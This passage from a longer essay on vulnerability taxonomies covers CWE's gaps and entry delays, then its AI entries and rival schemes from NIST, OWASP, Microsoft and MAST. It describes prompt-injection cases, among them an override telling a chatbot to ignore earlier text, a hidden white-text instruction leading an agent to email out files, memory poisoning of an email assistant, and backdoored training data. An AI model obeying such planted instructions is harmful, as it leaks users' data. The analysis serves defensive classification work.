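Finally, a chain works poorly as an identifier. "CWE-125" fits in a database field, a contract or a tool's report, and its meaning stays fairly stable when MITRE rewrites the entry. The three triples that describe Heartbleed are too long for most of these uses, and they change whenever the framework's vocabulary changes. Numbering every valid combination would solve this but bring back the long list that facets are meant to replace.

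CWE's numbered entries therefore suit people who need to refer quickly to a known kind of mistake, such as a buyer writing a contract or a developer looking up a warning. IBM's scheme suits a manager who tracks hundreds of defects and needs only a few values for each. The Bugs Framework is best for studying individual vulnerabilities closely and for finding those with a common cause. Bojanova's example is BadAlloc, a pattern behind more than 25 CVE Records, in which a program fails to check a requested size, miscalculates it, reserves too little memory and then writes past the end. Under CWE, these records could be split among integer overflows and several kinds of buffer error, while a search for this chain of errors would find them together.

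The approaches can also be used together. Bojanova intends the framework to add detail to CWE and CVE, and the procedure for describing a vulnerability ends with recommending a CWE number for the NVD. An analyst could keep that number as the name of the weakness and attach the chain to the record to show how the flaw arose.

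## What the catalogue misses and how new entries get in

An analyst can recommend a CWE number only if MITRE has written an entry for the mistake. Andy Meza and colleagues ran into this problem when they examined OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design. One of its encryption circuits passed intermediate results to its outputs, which can help an attacker work out secret data. According to UC San Diego's *Putting a Name to a Face*, the weakness is common, but CWE had no entry for it. The researchers proposed one, and MITRE published it as CWE-1431 on 3 April 2025.

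### Three kinds of gap

CWE-1431 filled the simplest kind of gap, where specialists know about a flaw but the catalogue lacks it. To fill such a gap, someone only has to propose an entry and help write it.

Nobody can catalogue a flaw before someone describes it. Modern processors guess which instructions a program will need next and run them early. If a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its internal memory, and an attacker can deduce secrets from them. Researchers published the first of these "transient execution" attacks, Meltdown and Spectre, in January 2018. Processors had been making such guesses for many years by then, so the weakness was already in a huge number of computers.

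A CWE entry can also fit a flaw but be too general to act on. Many programs search text with patterns called regular expressions. The pattern (a+)+b, for example, matches one or more groups of the letter a, followed by a b. If an attacker sends 30 a's and no b, some matching software tries all of the more than 500 million ways to divide the a's into groups before reporting no match. A few such requests can stall a server.

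Until 2021, the CWE entries closest to regular-expression denial of service (ReDoS) attacks were CWE-407, for inefficient algorithms, and the class CWE-400, for uncontrolled resource use. A developer who read them would learn to limit how much work one user can cause. The specific remedy is to avoid putting one repetition inside another in a regular expression, or to use matching software that doesn't retry every combination.

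### From proposal to publication

Adding a single entry can take a lot of work, as it did for the newest hardware entry, CWE-1461 (Hardware Simulation/Synthesis Mismatch). Engineers describe a chip in a language such as Verilog and simulate the description to check it. A synthesis tool then translates the description into logic gates. The entry covers differences between the simulation and the resulting circuit that affect security.

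An old example of the problem comes from a Verilog proposal by Accellera (2002), a standards body for chip design. Two blocks of code run on the same clock signal. One sets A to 0 and then to 1, while the other copies A into B. Verilog lets the two blocks interleave in any order, so B can end up as 0 or 1. The simulator may produce one value and the synthesis tool the other. If B controlled a debugging port, engineers could see the port locked in every simulation and then manufacture a chip with it open.

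MITRE's *External Submissions Review Phases* divides the process for outside proposals into four stages with 18 phases. The submitter first fills out a web form, which MITRE's *Contribute Weakness Content to CWE* requires to include details of the weakness, related entries and references. MITRE's team then opens a discussion page on GitHub, checks the proposal for common problems, and accepts or rejects it after talking to the submitter.

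In the second stage, MITRE asks for more than ten further fields, including consequences, mitigations and examples of faulty code. It advises submitters not to spend much effort on the examples before it has accepted the general idea. The team then assigns a number, converts the text to CWE's data format and agrees on final details such as credits. The last stage is publication in a new version. MITRE updates the list three or four times a year, so even a finished entry may wait months. The procedure sets no deadline for any phase.

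A working group of 26 people, including Bojanova and Christey, contributed to CWE-1461. They came from chip companies such as Intel and NXP, design-tool makers, universities and government. MITRE credits the group with refining the weakness's scope, examples and relationship to existing entries. The group drafted some of the text with AI, and experts reviewed and edited it.

The entry's name is still debatable. Under MITRE's *Guidelines for Content Submissions*, a name should state the intended behaviour and the mistake, plus the resource and technology where they matter. "Mismatch" arguably describes the result of a mistake, such as writing two blocks whose order affects the outcome, rather than the mistake itself.

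According to the same guidelines, proposals get stuck partly because submitters often describe an attack or a missing protection, and somebody then has to work out the underlying mistake. A newly discovered weakness may also require original research or highly specialised knowledge. The parts of CWE that cover injection and buffer overflows are stable, but others are "less mature", and one proposal there can force editors to add or retire several entries.

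All of this favours proposals that resemble existing entries. Spectre, for example, became known as an attack, and CWE had no hardware section for the weakness behind it. A new variant of buffer overflow would have been much easier to add.

On 10 April 2025 Christey spoke about these problems at VulnCon, a vulnerability management conference. MITRE's *CWE Videos* lists "difficult classification gaps" and the balance between quality and speed among the topics. A hasty entry can cause lasting confusion, as CWE-391 did for twenty years by combining three different mistakes. But while mappers wait for a new entry, they still have to label new flaws somehow, and those labels stay in the records after the right entry appears.

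MITRE also wants outsiders to do more of the work of developing CWE content. At VulnCon in 2024, Alec Summers presented a strategy of "federating" this work among community groups. The group behind CWE-1461 fits this strategy, although it would be hard to gather 26 experts for every missing weakness.

### How long entries have taken

The table compares the first public description of four weaknesses with their first specific CWE entries. Transient execution has two rows because MITRE later added a more detailed family of entries.

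| Weakness | Public description | CWE entry | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation/synthesis mismatch | 2002 or earlier | CWE-1461, October 2026 | At least 24 years |
| Regular-expression denial of service | 2003 | CWE-1333, March 2021 | About 18 years |
| Prototype pollution | 2018 | CWE-1321, December 2020 | Over 2 years |
| Transient execution, first entry | January 2018 | CWE-1342, October 2021 | Almost 4 years |
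| Transient execution, later family | January 2018 | CWE-1420 to CWE-1423, early 2024 | About 6 years |

Scott Crosby described ReDoS in 2003, before CWE existed, so the catalogue accounts for at most 15 years of the 18-year delay. Olivier Arteau presented prototype pollution at the NorthSec conference in 2018. JavaScript objects inherit properties from a shared object called a prototype, so a visitor whose input can alter the prototype can change objects throughout the program.

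The longest delay is the hardest to interpret because Accellera described the mismatch as a problem of getting chips to work correctly, and security specialists may not have recognised it as a weakness until much later. CWE also did not accept hardware weaknesses until 2020. Four cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and slow cases attract more attention, but these four show that a flaw can be public for years without a suitable CWE number. Entries for weaknesses specific to AI have also been delayed.

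MITRE released the first entry for transient execution, CWE-1342, on 28 October 2021 to cover information left in a processor's internal state. Later entries distinguish between routes to a leak, so a designer can check for each one separately. SemiWiki describes CWE-1421 as covering shared internal state, CWE-1422 as covering the forwarding of stale data and CWE-1423 as covering corrupted predictors, the parts of a processor that make the guesses.

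Two of these additions, CWE-1421 and CWE-1423, are on the 2025 list of most important hardware weaknesses, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE MIHW Key Insights* (2025). CWE-1431, the OpenTitan weakness, was among the experts' extra suggestions months after its publication. None of the three could have been on the previous list, in 2021, because they had no entries then.

### Hardware arrives in 2020

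For its first 14 years, CWE covered only software. MITRE announced in October 2019 that it was looking into covering hardware, which it had considered "for a number of years". One of its examples was Rowhammer, an attack researchers had described in 2014, in which a program repeatedly accesses one row of a memory chip until data in a neighbouring row changes.

CWE began covering hardware in February 2020, when version 4.0 included about 30 hardware weaknesses. MITRE added 27 more in June, 15 in August and 20 in December, bringing the total to about 90 in less than a year. Researchers can hardly have discovered 90 kinds of hardware flaw that quickly, so most entries must describe problems specialists already knew.

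Adding hardware weaknesses also meant changing the data format, which MITRE had designed for software. Editors could not list Verilog as a weakness's language until version 4.0, or simulation as a detection method until version 4.6. They had no development stages designed for hardware until version 5.0.

Growth soon slowed. The hardware section had roughly 100 entries in 2021, judging by MITRE's *2021 CWE MIHW* (2021), and 110 in version 4.19. The weakness in OpenTitan was common but still had no entry in early 2025, so the slowdown may not mean that the section was nearly complete. That September, MITRE's hardware group scheduled a meeting on gaps it had found while preparing the 2025 list (MITRE, 2025).

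### Estimating what nobody has seen

Statisticians have a method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Alan Turing devised it during wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is:

Chance that the next item belongs to a new class ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once. Suppose an analyst reads 20 vulnerabilities and sorts them into eight kinds, which occur 8, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times. Four kinds occur once, so the chance that the next vulnerability is of a new kind is about 4/20, or 20 percent.

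Comparing each of the 20 vulnerabilities with the other 19 shows why this works. Four are of a kind that none of the others share, so each would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 19. If the next vulnerability comes from the same source in the same way, it should have about the same chance, four in 20, of being a new kind.

The estimate gives the combined chance of all the missing kinds, which could be a few fairly common ones or hundreds of rare ones. A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the minimum number of missing kinds as f₁² / (2f₂), where f₂ is the number of kinds that occur exactly twice. In the example, this gives 4² / (2 × 2) = 4, so at least four kinds are probably missing.

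Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applied these methods to software testing by comparing a fuzzing tool, or fuzzer, to a biologist collecting species. Each input is an observation, and each route through the program is a species. If a fuzzer has run a million inputs and 50 routes have occurred only once, the next input has about a 50 in a million chance of taking a new route. A tester can use this figure to decide when to stop.

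The method works well if the fuzzer generates every input in the same random way. Many fuzzers instead use their earlier findings to choose the next input. In 2021 Böhme and two colleagues found that the usual estimators substantially underestimate the chance that such a fuzzer will discover something new.

### Why the estimate misleads for CWE

The formula gives a reassuringly low estimate for the 2025 Top 25 data. The data covered 571 weaknesses, and the 40 highest-ranked had 31,535 mappings between them. Even if each of the other 531 had only one mapping, the estimate would be 531/32,066, or 1.7 percent.

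But this is the chance that the next mapping uses a CWE number absent from that year's data, such as one for an obscure variant. Mappers can use only existing numbers, so a weakness missing from CWE can never appear as a new class, however common it is.

Flaws without their own entry usually get an existing CWE number. In 2018 Arteau found prototype pollution in lodash, a popular JavaScript library. The record for that flaw, CVE-2018-3721, describes it as "Modification of Assumed-Immutable Data", the name of CWE-471. The new kind of flaw therefore added one to the count for an existing weakness. If mappers always did this, n would grow while f₁ did not, and the estimate would fall towards zero even if researchers were discovering new kinds every week. Mapping errors can also raise the estimate, because a rarely used number chosen by mistake is counted as a rare kind of flaw.

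Accurate labels would not solve the problem, because researchers and attackers don't search for flaws at random. They look where their tools work, where a reward is likely or where somebody has just found something interesting. After Meltdown and Spectre, researchers found a series of related attacks on processors. A sample of vulnerabilities from 2017, however large, would have given no hint of these attacks, because hardly anyone was looking for them. Researchers learn from earlier discoveries much as an adaptive fuzzer does, so the estimate is probably too low here as well.

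Some flaws also rarely become public. Several hardware weaknesses that experts consider important are missing from MITRE's main 2025 list. MITRE suggests that these weaknesses may be new, or that companies may fix them before selling the product.

Simple flaws may be overrepresented among public vulnerabilities. Momot (2025), in *Escaping Cantor's Find-Fix Cycle*, suggests that most CVE Records probably involve the immediate violation of a constraint rather than bad interactions between parts or layers of a system. Momot labels this as work in progress. If it is right, the records alone can't show whether bad interactions are rarer or just harder to find.

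### What a catch-all label reveals

Flaws that mappers could not classify are a more promising place to look for missing entries. Their number is a poor measure of what CWE lacks, since a mapper may use a label such as the NVD's "Other" only because the list of choices is short, and many flaws that fit no entry are given an existing CWE number anyway. The descriptions are more useful, because if several unclassified records describe the same mistake, editors have a candidate for a new entry and some real examples to put in it.

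Gaps in the catalogue are easier to find if labels separate flaws that fit no entry from flaws with too little information to classify. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-51679* (2026), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in the OR1200, an open-source processor. It lists the flaw's type as "Unavailable / Other", which could mean either. The description is much clearer and reports a mismatch between the engineers' design and the list of gates produced from it. INCIBE published the page on 26 August 2026, two months before mappers could use CWE-1461 for this problem.

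Restricting mappers to a short list makes such signals harder to find. In 2019 MITRE promised to expand view 1003, the simplified list for vulnerability databases, if data showed that weaknesses outside it were becoming more common. MITRE also said in the announcement that new vulnerabilities would go into view 1003 "where possible". Closely following this plan would reduce the evidence in analysts' labels that the view needed to change. To find that evidence, someone would have to read the vulnerability descriptions or use labels from CNAs that choose from the full catalogue.

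### What growth says about completeness

Cyentia Institute's *The Evolving CVE Landscape* found that the number of different weaknesses in a month's CVE Records rose from 20 to more than 130 over a decade. This rise may overstate the increase in the variety of flaws. NVD analysts chose from a list of only 19 entries until 2016, so the low starting figure probably reflects the options they had. The number of records also grew, and a larger sample usually contains more kinds of weakness.

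The size of the catalogue is just as hard to interpret, because MITRE can add entries without anyone discovering a new kind of flaw. CWE grew from 808 weaknesses in September 2019 to 916 in December 2020, mostly because MITRE opened the hardware section. In January 2019 it had added 89 entries for code quality problems that affect security only indirectly, and in June 2020 it gave Improper Input Validation six new children for different kinds of check.

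Between December 2020 and October 2026, the total rose by only 40, to 956. This slow growth could mean that the catalogue is nearly complete or that difficult proposals take years to process. The long waits for CWE-1333 and CWE-1431 make the second explanation more likely, at least for some parts of CWE.

The age of the flaws in new entries would be a better guide to whether MITRE is keeping up with known weaknesses than the number of entries. CWE 5.0 added 16 weaknesses. If researchers had first described most of them within the past year or two, MITRE would be keeping up. If most were as old as the simulation mismatch, MITRE would still be working through a backlog, and other familiar weaknesses would probably be missing too.

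## How AI failures are classified now

CWE has few entries for AI. In April 2026, MITRE gathered them in view 1448, which held 17 of the 944 weaknesses in CWE version 4.20, according to MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*. Thirteen also occur in ordinary software, including path traversal, cross-site scripting and missing authorisation. The other four are specific to AI.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Level | Added | Use for real vulnerabilities |
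|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | A recognition system mistakes an altered image or sound for something else | Class | March 2018 | Allowed with review |
| CWE-1426 | A product does not properly check what a generative model produces | Base | July 2024 | Discouraged |
| CWE-1427 | A product mixes outside text with its own instructions to a language model | Base | November 2024 | Allowed |
| CWE-1434 | A generative model's settings produce too many errors | Base | September 2025 | Allowed |

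The view has two groupings. CWE-1446, *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, is for weaknesses unique to AI and contains the four entries above. CWE-1447, *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML*, is for weaknesses that also occur in many products without AI. By these definitions no weakness belongs in both groupings, but MITRE put CWE-1426, CWE-1427 and CWE-1434 in both. CWE-1427, for example, concerns the prompts a product sends to a language model, so it can hardly occur in a product without one. Because of the overlap, the two groupings' totals add up to 20, although the view contains only 17 different weaknesses.

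MITRE recorded no change to the members of the AI-specific grouping in CWE 5.0, so none of the release's 16 new weaknesses was added to it, and the three entries are still in both places.

### Altered images and sounds

CWE-1039 covers products that use machine learning to recognise things and mishandle inputs that someone has altered to cause errors. An attacker might make a change to a photograph that a person wouldn't notice but that causes the system to identify a different object.

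This works because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a system computes a score for "cat" by multiplying each of an image's 150,000 colour values by a weight and adding the results. If a typical weight has a size of 0.01, and the attacker moves every value by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15. That can be enough to make it higher than the correct answer's score. Real networks are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in much the same way.

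Researchers had described adversarial inputs for image-recognition networks by 2013. CVE Find's *CWE-1039 Detail* (2018) dates the entry to 29 March 2018, more than four years later. MITRE made major updates to it in April 2025 and changed its description again in CWE 5.0.

Few vulnerabilities are assigned to CWE-1039. In July 2026, GCVE's database page for the entry, *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism*, listed six. One of them let an attacker fool Windows Hello, the system for signing in to Windows with a face or fingerprint. The low count is poor evidence of how common the weakness is, because researchers usually demonstrate these attacks on models in a laboratory, and a CVE Record needs a product.

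### Prompt injection

A prompt is the text that a program sends to a language model. In September 2022, the programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, for attacks that insert new instructions into a prompt. MITRE published the matching entry, CWE-1427, 26 months later, on 19 November 2024.

People had told MITRE about the gap long before that. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a copy of the entry, credits one contributor with a proposal in March 2023 and another with a proposal that August. In June 2024, Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian made the submission that became the entry. MITRE therefore had a proposal for almost 20 of the 26 months. The wait was about as long as the one for prototype pollution and far shorter than the one for regular-expression denial of service, but prompt injection was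 much more widely discussed than either.

MITRE's main example is a program that explains the difference between two CWE entries. A visitor types two entry numbers, and the program inserts them into a sentence that it sends to a chatbot. If an attacker types a number followed by an instruction to ignore everything so far and write a poem about parrots in the style of a pirate, the chatbot explains the difference and then adds a poem.

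MITRE fixes the program by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits. As in the SQL injection example with numeric IDs, this works because valid input has a rigid form. It doesn't help a program whose users need to type ordinary sentences, which is what most people want a language model for.

Language models have no real equivalent of SQL's prepared statements. The model receives the developer's instructions and the visitor's text as one sequence, and its training determines how much weight each part gets. MITRE acknowledges that the model often can't distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones.

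MITRE's ratings of the remedies look generous. It gives a "high" effectiveness rating to designs that remove misleading or dangerous characters and mark user input as untrusted. But a malicious instruction can consist entirely of ordinary words, so there may be no dangerous characters to remove. In another example, an agent that tells jokes has a secret token in its instructions and reveals it when a user asks. MITRE adds an instruction never to repeat the token and considers the risk "significantly mitigated". It then recommends keeping secrets out of the instructions altogether, and only this second repair works regardless of what the user types.

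The real vulnerabilities in the entry are more encouraging because several are chains. In CVE-2024-5565, a library uses a language model to write database queries and draw charts of the results. An attacker's prompt makes the model produce other Python code instead of the charting code, and the library runs it. MITRE records this as prompt injection (CWE-1427) leading to code injection (CWE-94). A developer can prevent most of the damage by restricting the generated code to drawing charts, even if every prompt injection succeeds.

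### Output that nobody checks

CWE-1426, Improper Validation of Generative AI Output, covers that later step. It applies when a product calls a model whose output it can't directly control, then uses the output without making sure it fits the product's security, content or privacy policy.

According to MITRE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, members of its AI working group wrote this entry in June and July 2024, and MITRE published it on 16 July, two weeks after they submitted it. The group and MITRE's project leaders decided that publishing early and adding detail later would be more useful. By April 2025 MITRE was discouraging mappers from using the entry, because it might still change and people might apply it to other problems with output. It was still discouraged in July 2026, when GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* listed only three vulnerabilities under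 it.

One vulnerability with this label affects Mattermost, a workplace messaging program. According to GCVE, Mattermost's AI plugin failed to restrict which domains the language model could ask it to contact. A user could inject a prompt to extract data from servers the victim could reach. CWE-1426 is a reasonable label because the address was part of the model's output and the plugin didn't check it. CWE-1427 would also be reasonable because the attack began with a prompt. So would Server-Side Request Forgery (CWE-918), an older weakness in which a server fetches an address without checking that it is an intended destination. CWE-918 is not specific to AI, but it points most directly to the repair, which is a list of permitted domains.

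MITRE's directions added to the confusion. In its version 4.17 notes on CWE-1426, MITRE told mappers to use CWE-77, the class for command injection, for most prompt injection attacks. CWE-1427, a child of CWE-77, had by then existed for more than four months, so a mapper who followed the advice would have chosen the less specific of the two entries.

### Settings

Generative models choose among possible next words at random, with better chances for some words than others. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favours the likeliest words. If each option i has a score sᵢ and the temperature is T, then:

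Chance of option i = exp(sᵢ / T) / sum of exp(sⱼ / T) over all options j

MITRE's *Insecure Setting of Generative AI/ML Model Inference Parameters* (CWE-1434) gives the example of a coding assistant whose temperature has been set to 1.5 instead of the default of 1. The higher temperature makes the assistant more likely to recommend a software package that does not exist. An attacker can predict the name of such a package, publish a malicious package under that name, and wait for programmers to run the assistant's code, which downloads it.

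Suppose the assistant is choosing between a real name with a score of 5 and an invented one with a score of 2.

| Temperature | Chance of the invented name |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | About 1 in 3.3 million |
| 1 | 4.7% |
| 1.5 | 11.9% |

MITRE therefore suggests a lower temperature, such as 0.2, though it warns that some risk remains. But under the same formula, lowering the temperature makes the invented name more likely if that name has the higher score. Its chance rises from 88 percent at a temperature of 1.5 to almost 100 percent at 0.2. This matters because MITRE notes that a model may invent the same name regularly, and an attacker would choose such a name. MITRE also suggests verifying that each package exists and comes from a trusted party, which works whichever name has the higher score.

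A MITRE staff member submitted this entry in June 2024, and a subgroup of the AI working group met from February to August 2025 to develop it. The description still says that inference parameters, which apply when a finished model is in use, affect the "learning rate" and can stop a model from converging, but learning rate and convergence belong to training. MITRE also knew of no clear example among CVE Records when it published the entry. It suggests this may be because reports describe the harm but omit the setting behind it, or because researchers testing a product from the outside can't see its settings.

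### Stages of development for AI

CWE 5.0 lets editors name stages of AI development in an entry. CWE-1427 now lists "Training" as a stage when the weakness can arise and "Prompting" as a stage when testers can detect it. CWE-1434 lists "Fine-tuning", the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, as a stage when developers can apply a mitigation.

Editors have not applied the new stages to every entry. CWE-1434 still puts mistakes during model training under "Build and Compilation", the stage that turns ordinary source code into a program a computer can run. A reader who searches the catalogue for everything that can go wrong in training would miss this entry.

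MITRE is also reorganising the people who write such entries. The AI working group's task is to find and fill gaps in the catalogue's coverage of AI, according to MITRE's *CWE Community WGs & SIGs*. In September 2026 MITRE announced a Cross-Domain Special Interest Group, which combines earlier efforts on separate fields, including software, hardware and AI. A combined group suits AI because most of the listed weaknesses are general, but specialists in training models may find less of their own work on the agenda.

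### Attacks in search of a weakness

In its notes on the view, MITRE says it is still difficult to distinguish common attacks on AI from the underlying weaknesses. Research has focused on how to attack AI systems, what damage the attacks cause and how to limit that damage. MITRE expects this focus with any new technology, and the same thing happened with Spectre.

MITRE, for example, lists "prompt injection" as an alternate term under CWE-1427, but comments that the term refers to the attack, whichever weakness is responsible. In its notes on CWE-1426, MITRE suggests that many reported prompt injections are ordinary injection flaws in which the dangerous input comes from a model. It compares them to second-order SQL injection, in which a program stores an attacker's text safely and later puts it into a command unsafely. The database that stored the text is not at fault, and by the same reasoning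 the model may not be at fault in the case of the chart-drawing library.

How far this comparison holds depends on the distinction between control and data. In traditional software, control means the instructions that determine what a program does, and data means the material it works on. A Cisco blog post argues that AI systems generally do not separate the two, and that this makes weaknesses harder to identify and manage. MITRE thinks people in AI overstate this difference from traditional software. CWE defines most weaknesses by an insecure behaviour, whether that behaviour comes from the design, code, configuration or data.

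MITRE is right that a weakness can be defined without reference to its cause. "The product obeys instructions from an untrusted source" describes a mistake clearly, however the product came to do so. But CWE entries also contain advice, which depends heavily on the cause. A programmer who replaces a badly built query with a prepared statement can be confident that the repair works every time, whereas retraining a model can only make the bad behaviour rarer. For CWE-1427, MITRE accordingly advises testers to repeat each test several times and to start again whenever the model changes.

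### Whether a model can have a vulnerability

When a model obeys hidden instructions in every product that uses it, people disagree about whether it makes sense to issue a CVE Record for the model itself.

CISA has generally treated AI as a kind of software. MITRE's references for view 1448 include *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* (2023), by Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring of CISA. They argue that software security practices, including vulnerability identifiers, should apply to AI too. They consider an altered image that fools a classifier similar in concept to an input validation failure, though different in practice. Spring gave a talk titled "AI Systems Are Software Systems" at VulnCon in April 2026.

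The chip company NVIDIA took a different position in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* (2025), arguing that the exploitable flaw is in the software that loads a model, passes text to it or acts on its output. The model itself is a large set of numbers that turns inputs into outputs. Deserialization of Untrusted Data (CWE-502), one of the general weaknesses in view 1448, fits this account well. Some programs save models in a Python format called pickle, and a pickle file can contain commands that run when another program opens it. The developer of the loading program can fix this by using a safer format, without changing the numbers in the model.

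In the position paper *Mind the Gap* (2024), Bieringer, McGregor, Nichols and colleagues argue that adapting the established vulnerability disclosure process to AI is bound to fail because AI systems differ too much from the software that process was designed for. They want separate reporting for AI security and expect AI agents to increase the need for it.

The wording of CWE's four AI entries is mostly consistent with NVIDIA's position. Each entry describes a fault in "the product", which uses a recognition mechanism, calls a model, builds a prompt or relies on a badly configured component. However, MITRE also lists training as a stage at which CWE-1427 can arise, which implies that at least part of that weakness is in the model.

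Mattermost's record lists the affected versions, so customers can install a later one. A record that a certain model sometimes follows hidden instructions would be much less useful, because other models do the same at different rates and the developer can't offer a version that never does it. This difference is the strongest argument for NVIDIA's position.

The case against giving a model its own vulnerability record is weaker when the model has a backdoor. An attacker could plant examples in a model's training data so that it writes insecure code when it encounters a certain phrase but otherwise behaves normally. The software around the model may have no flaws. A record could identify the affected version of the model so that users know to replace it, as a record for a faulty library does. If each of 1,000 applications built on the model needed its own record instead, most of those records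 would probably never be written. The CVE Program published guidance on AI-related vulnerabilities in February 2025. Deciding case by case, based on whether some versions of a model have a flaw that others lack, seems more promising than one rule for all models.

### Attacks, risks and failures

Outside CWE, several organisations have published their own classifications, and they differ in what they set out to classify.

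NIST's main document on the subject, AI 100-2, classifies attacks. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce and colleagues, 2025), is based on the research literature. It divides attacks on predictive AI, which labels or forecasts things, into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Evasion includes the altered images of CWE-1039, and poisoning means corrupting the training data or the model. For generative AI, the main headings are supply-chain attacks, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection. NIST also sorts attacks by the attacker's aim, such as making a system unavailable, corrupting its results or extracting private information. One technique can therefore appear under several aims, much as one weakness can have several parents in CWE.

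The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free guidance for developers, ranks ten risks for applications that use language models. In December 2025 it added a second list of ten for AI agents, which take actions such as sending email or running code. Tenable (2025) quotes a description of the second list as a framework with "actionable mitigations". Volunteers and experts agree on what goes in both lists, as they did for the Top 25 before 2019, so the lists have the same strengths and faults as those ballots.

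OWASP's numbers are also poor identifiers. When MITRE published CWE-1426, it cited "LLM02: Insecure Output Handling" from OWASP's list. In the 2025 edition, that risk moved to fifth place under a slightly different name, and LLM02 became the number for disclosure of sensitive information. A report that cites "LLM02" without naming the edition is therefore ambiguous. A CWE number has a more stable meaning because it doesn't depend on rank.

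The two remaining approaches start from failures. Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) draws on the work of the company's red team, employees who attack its products to find flaws, and on interviews with other practitioners. It lists more than 20 failure modes, which Microsoft divides into security and safety failures, and separately into those that are new with agents and those that already existed in other AI systems.

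Microsoft's case study shows how its failure modes overlap. The red team tested an email assistant that could store facts in memory. An attacker emailed it an instruction to remember that certain messages should go to an outside address, and the assistant later forwarded them. This worked in 40 percent of trials, and in more than 80 percent after the team told the assistant to check its memory before replying. Microsoft presents the case as memory poisoning, but the attacker poisoned the memory through prompt injection, which Microsoft lists separately, and the attack did harm because the assistant could forward mail without asking anyone.

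The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) is instead based on failures in systems that nobody was attacking. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for systems in which several language models work together on tasks such as programming. Annotators read about 150 traces, which are step-by-step records of what the agents wrote and did, and derived 14 failure modes from the failures they saw. The modes fall into three groups: poor specification of the task or the system's design, breakdowns between agents, and failures to check the work. "Step repetition", for example, means that an agent needlessly repeats something it has already done.

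MAST seems to be the only one of these schemes with a published measure of agreement between raters. Its annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, about the same as the two researchers who reviewed the NVD's labels. They had first spent several rounds discussing their disagreements and refining the definitions, so people who know only the finished definitions might agree less. The team also had OpenAI's o1 language model apply the labels, and it matched the human annotators 94 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is the better guide because most failure modes are absent from most traces. If a mode occurs in one trace in ten, a rater who always answers "absent" is right 90 percent of the time but has a kappa of zero. The team has since used automatic labelling to extend its data to more than 1,600 traces.

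The MIT AI Risk Repository is broader than any of these. Slattery, Saeri, Grundy and colleagues (2024) collected 777 risks from 43 earlier classifications and sorted them in two ways, and later editions have added many more. One scheme has seven domains, such as misinformation and "privacy and security", with 23 narrower headings in the first edition. The other is faceted and records whether a human or an AI causes the risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. In the first edition, 51 percent of risks were attributed to an AI and 34 percent to a human. The rest had an unclear cause or some other one, because many source documents didn't specify a cause.

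Since the repository is compiled from documents, its counts measure what authors write about. A risk that appears in 30 documents may never have happened, and a common failure will be missing if nobody has put it in a classification. CVE Records have the opposite bias, because each one requires somebody to find an actual flaw.

### One failure under every scheme

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a contract from a supplier. The contract contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to email the other files in the folder to an outside address. The agent, which can read the folder and send email, obeys. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described this kind of attack, indirect prompt injection, in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023). This attack differs from the parrot example because the attacker never communicates with the agent, and the user is a victim.

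| Scheme | Nearest label | What the label names |
|---|---|---|
| CWE | CWE-1427, CWE-1426 or CWE-250 | A mistake in the product |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection | The attacker's method |
| OWASP, language models | Prompt Injection or Excessive Agency | An attack, or a surplus of permissions |
| OWASP, agents | Agent Goal Hijack | The effect on the agent |
| Microsoft | Cross-domain prompt injection | The route the instruction took |
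| MAST | Task derailment | What an observer sees in the trace |
| MIT repository | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | The subject area |

NIST, OWASP and Microsoft all have a heading for prompt injection, but only CWE classifies it by the developer's mistake, and its guidance on which entry to use is incomplete. CWE-1427 seems the obvious choice, since MITRE warns in its description about untrusted text from outside sources such as Wikipedia. But in the mapping notes, MITRE cautions that a different entry, which it does not name, may be needed when the prompt includes third-party material that the product should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection".

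An analyst could instead blame the failure to check the agent's email before it was sent, which is CWE-1426, but MITRE discourages the use of that number. CWE-250, Execution with Unnecessary Privileges, is also accurate, because an agent doesn't need to send email to summarise a contract. MITRE lists OWASP's term "Excessive Agency" as another name for CWE-250, one of the few direct links between two of the schemes.

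Each of the three CWE numbers corresponds to a different repair. Under CWE-1427, the developer would mark the contract's text as untrusted, which makes the agent less likely to obey instructions in it. Under CWE-1426, the developer would hold the email until a person or a separate program had approved it. Under CWE-250, the developer would remove the agent's access to email while it reads documents. Only this last repair reliably prevents the leak, but it cannot be used for an agent whose job is to answer email. As with SQL injection, the choice of label depends partly on which protection the analyst thinks the developer should have provided.

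The MIT repository's causal scheme has a similar problem. The attacker is human and acted intentionally, while the agent is an AI and leaked the files without anyone at the company intending it. Two careful people could therefore disagree on two of the three values. MAST fits worst because it is for systems of several agents, and its "task derailment" category would also describe an agent that wandered into an irrelevant but harmless topic.

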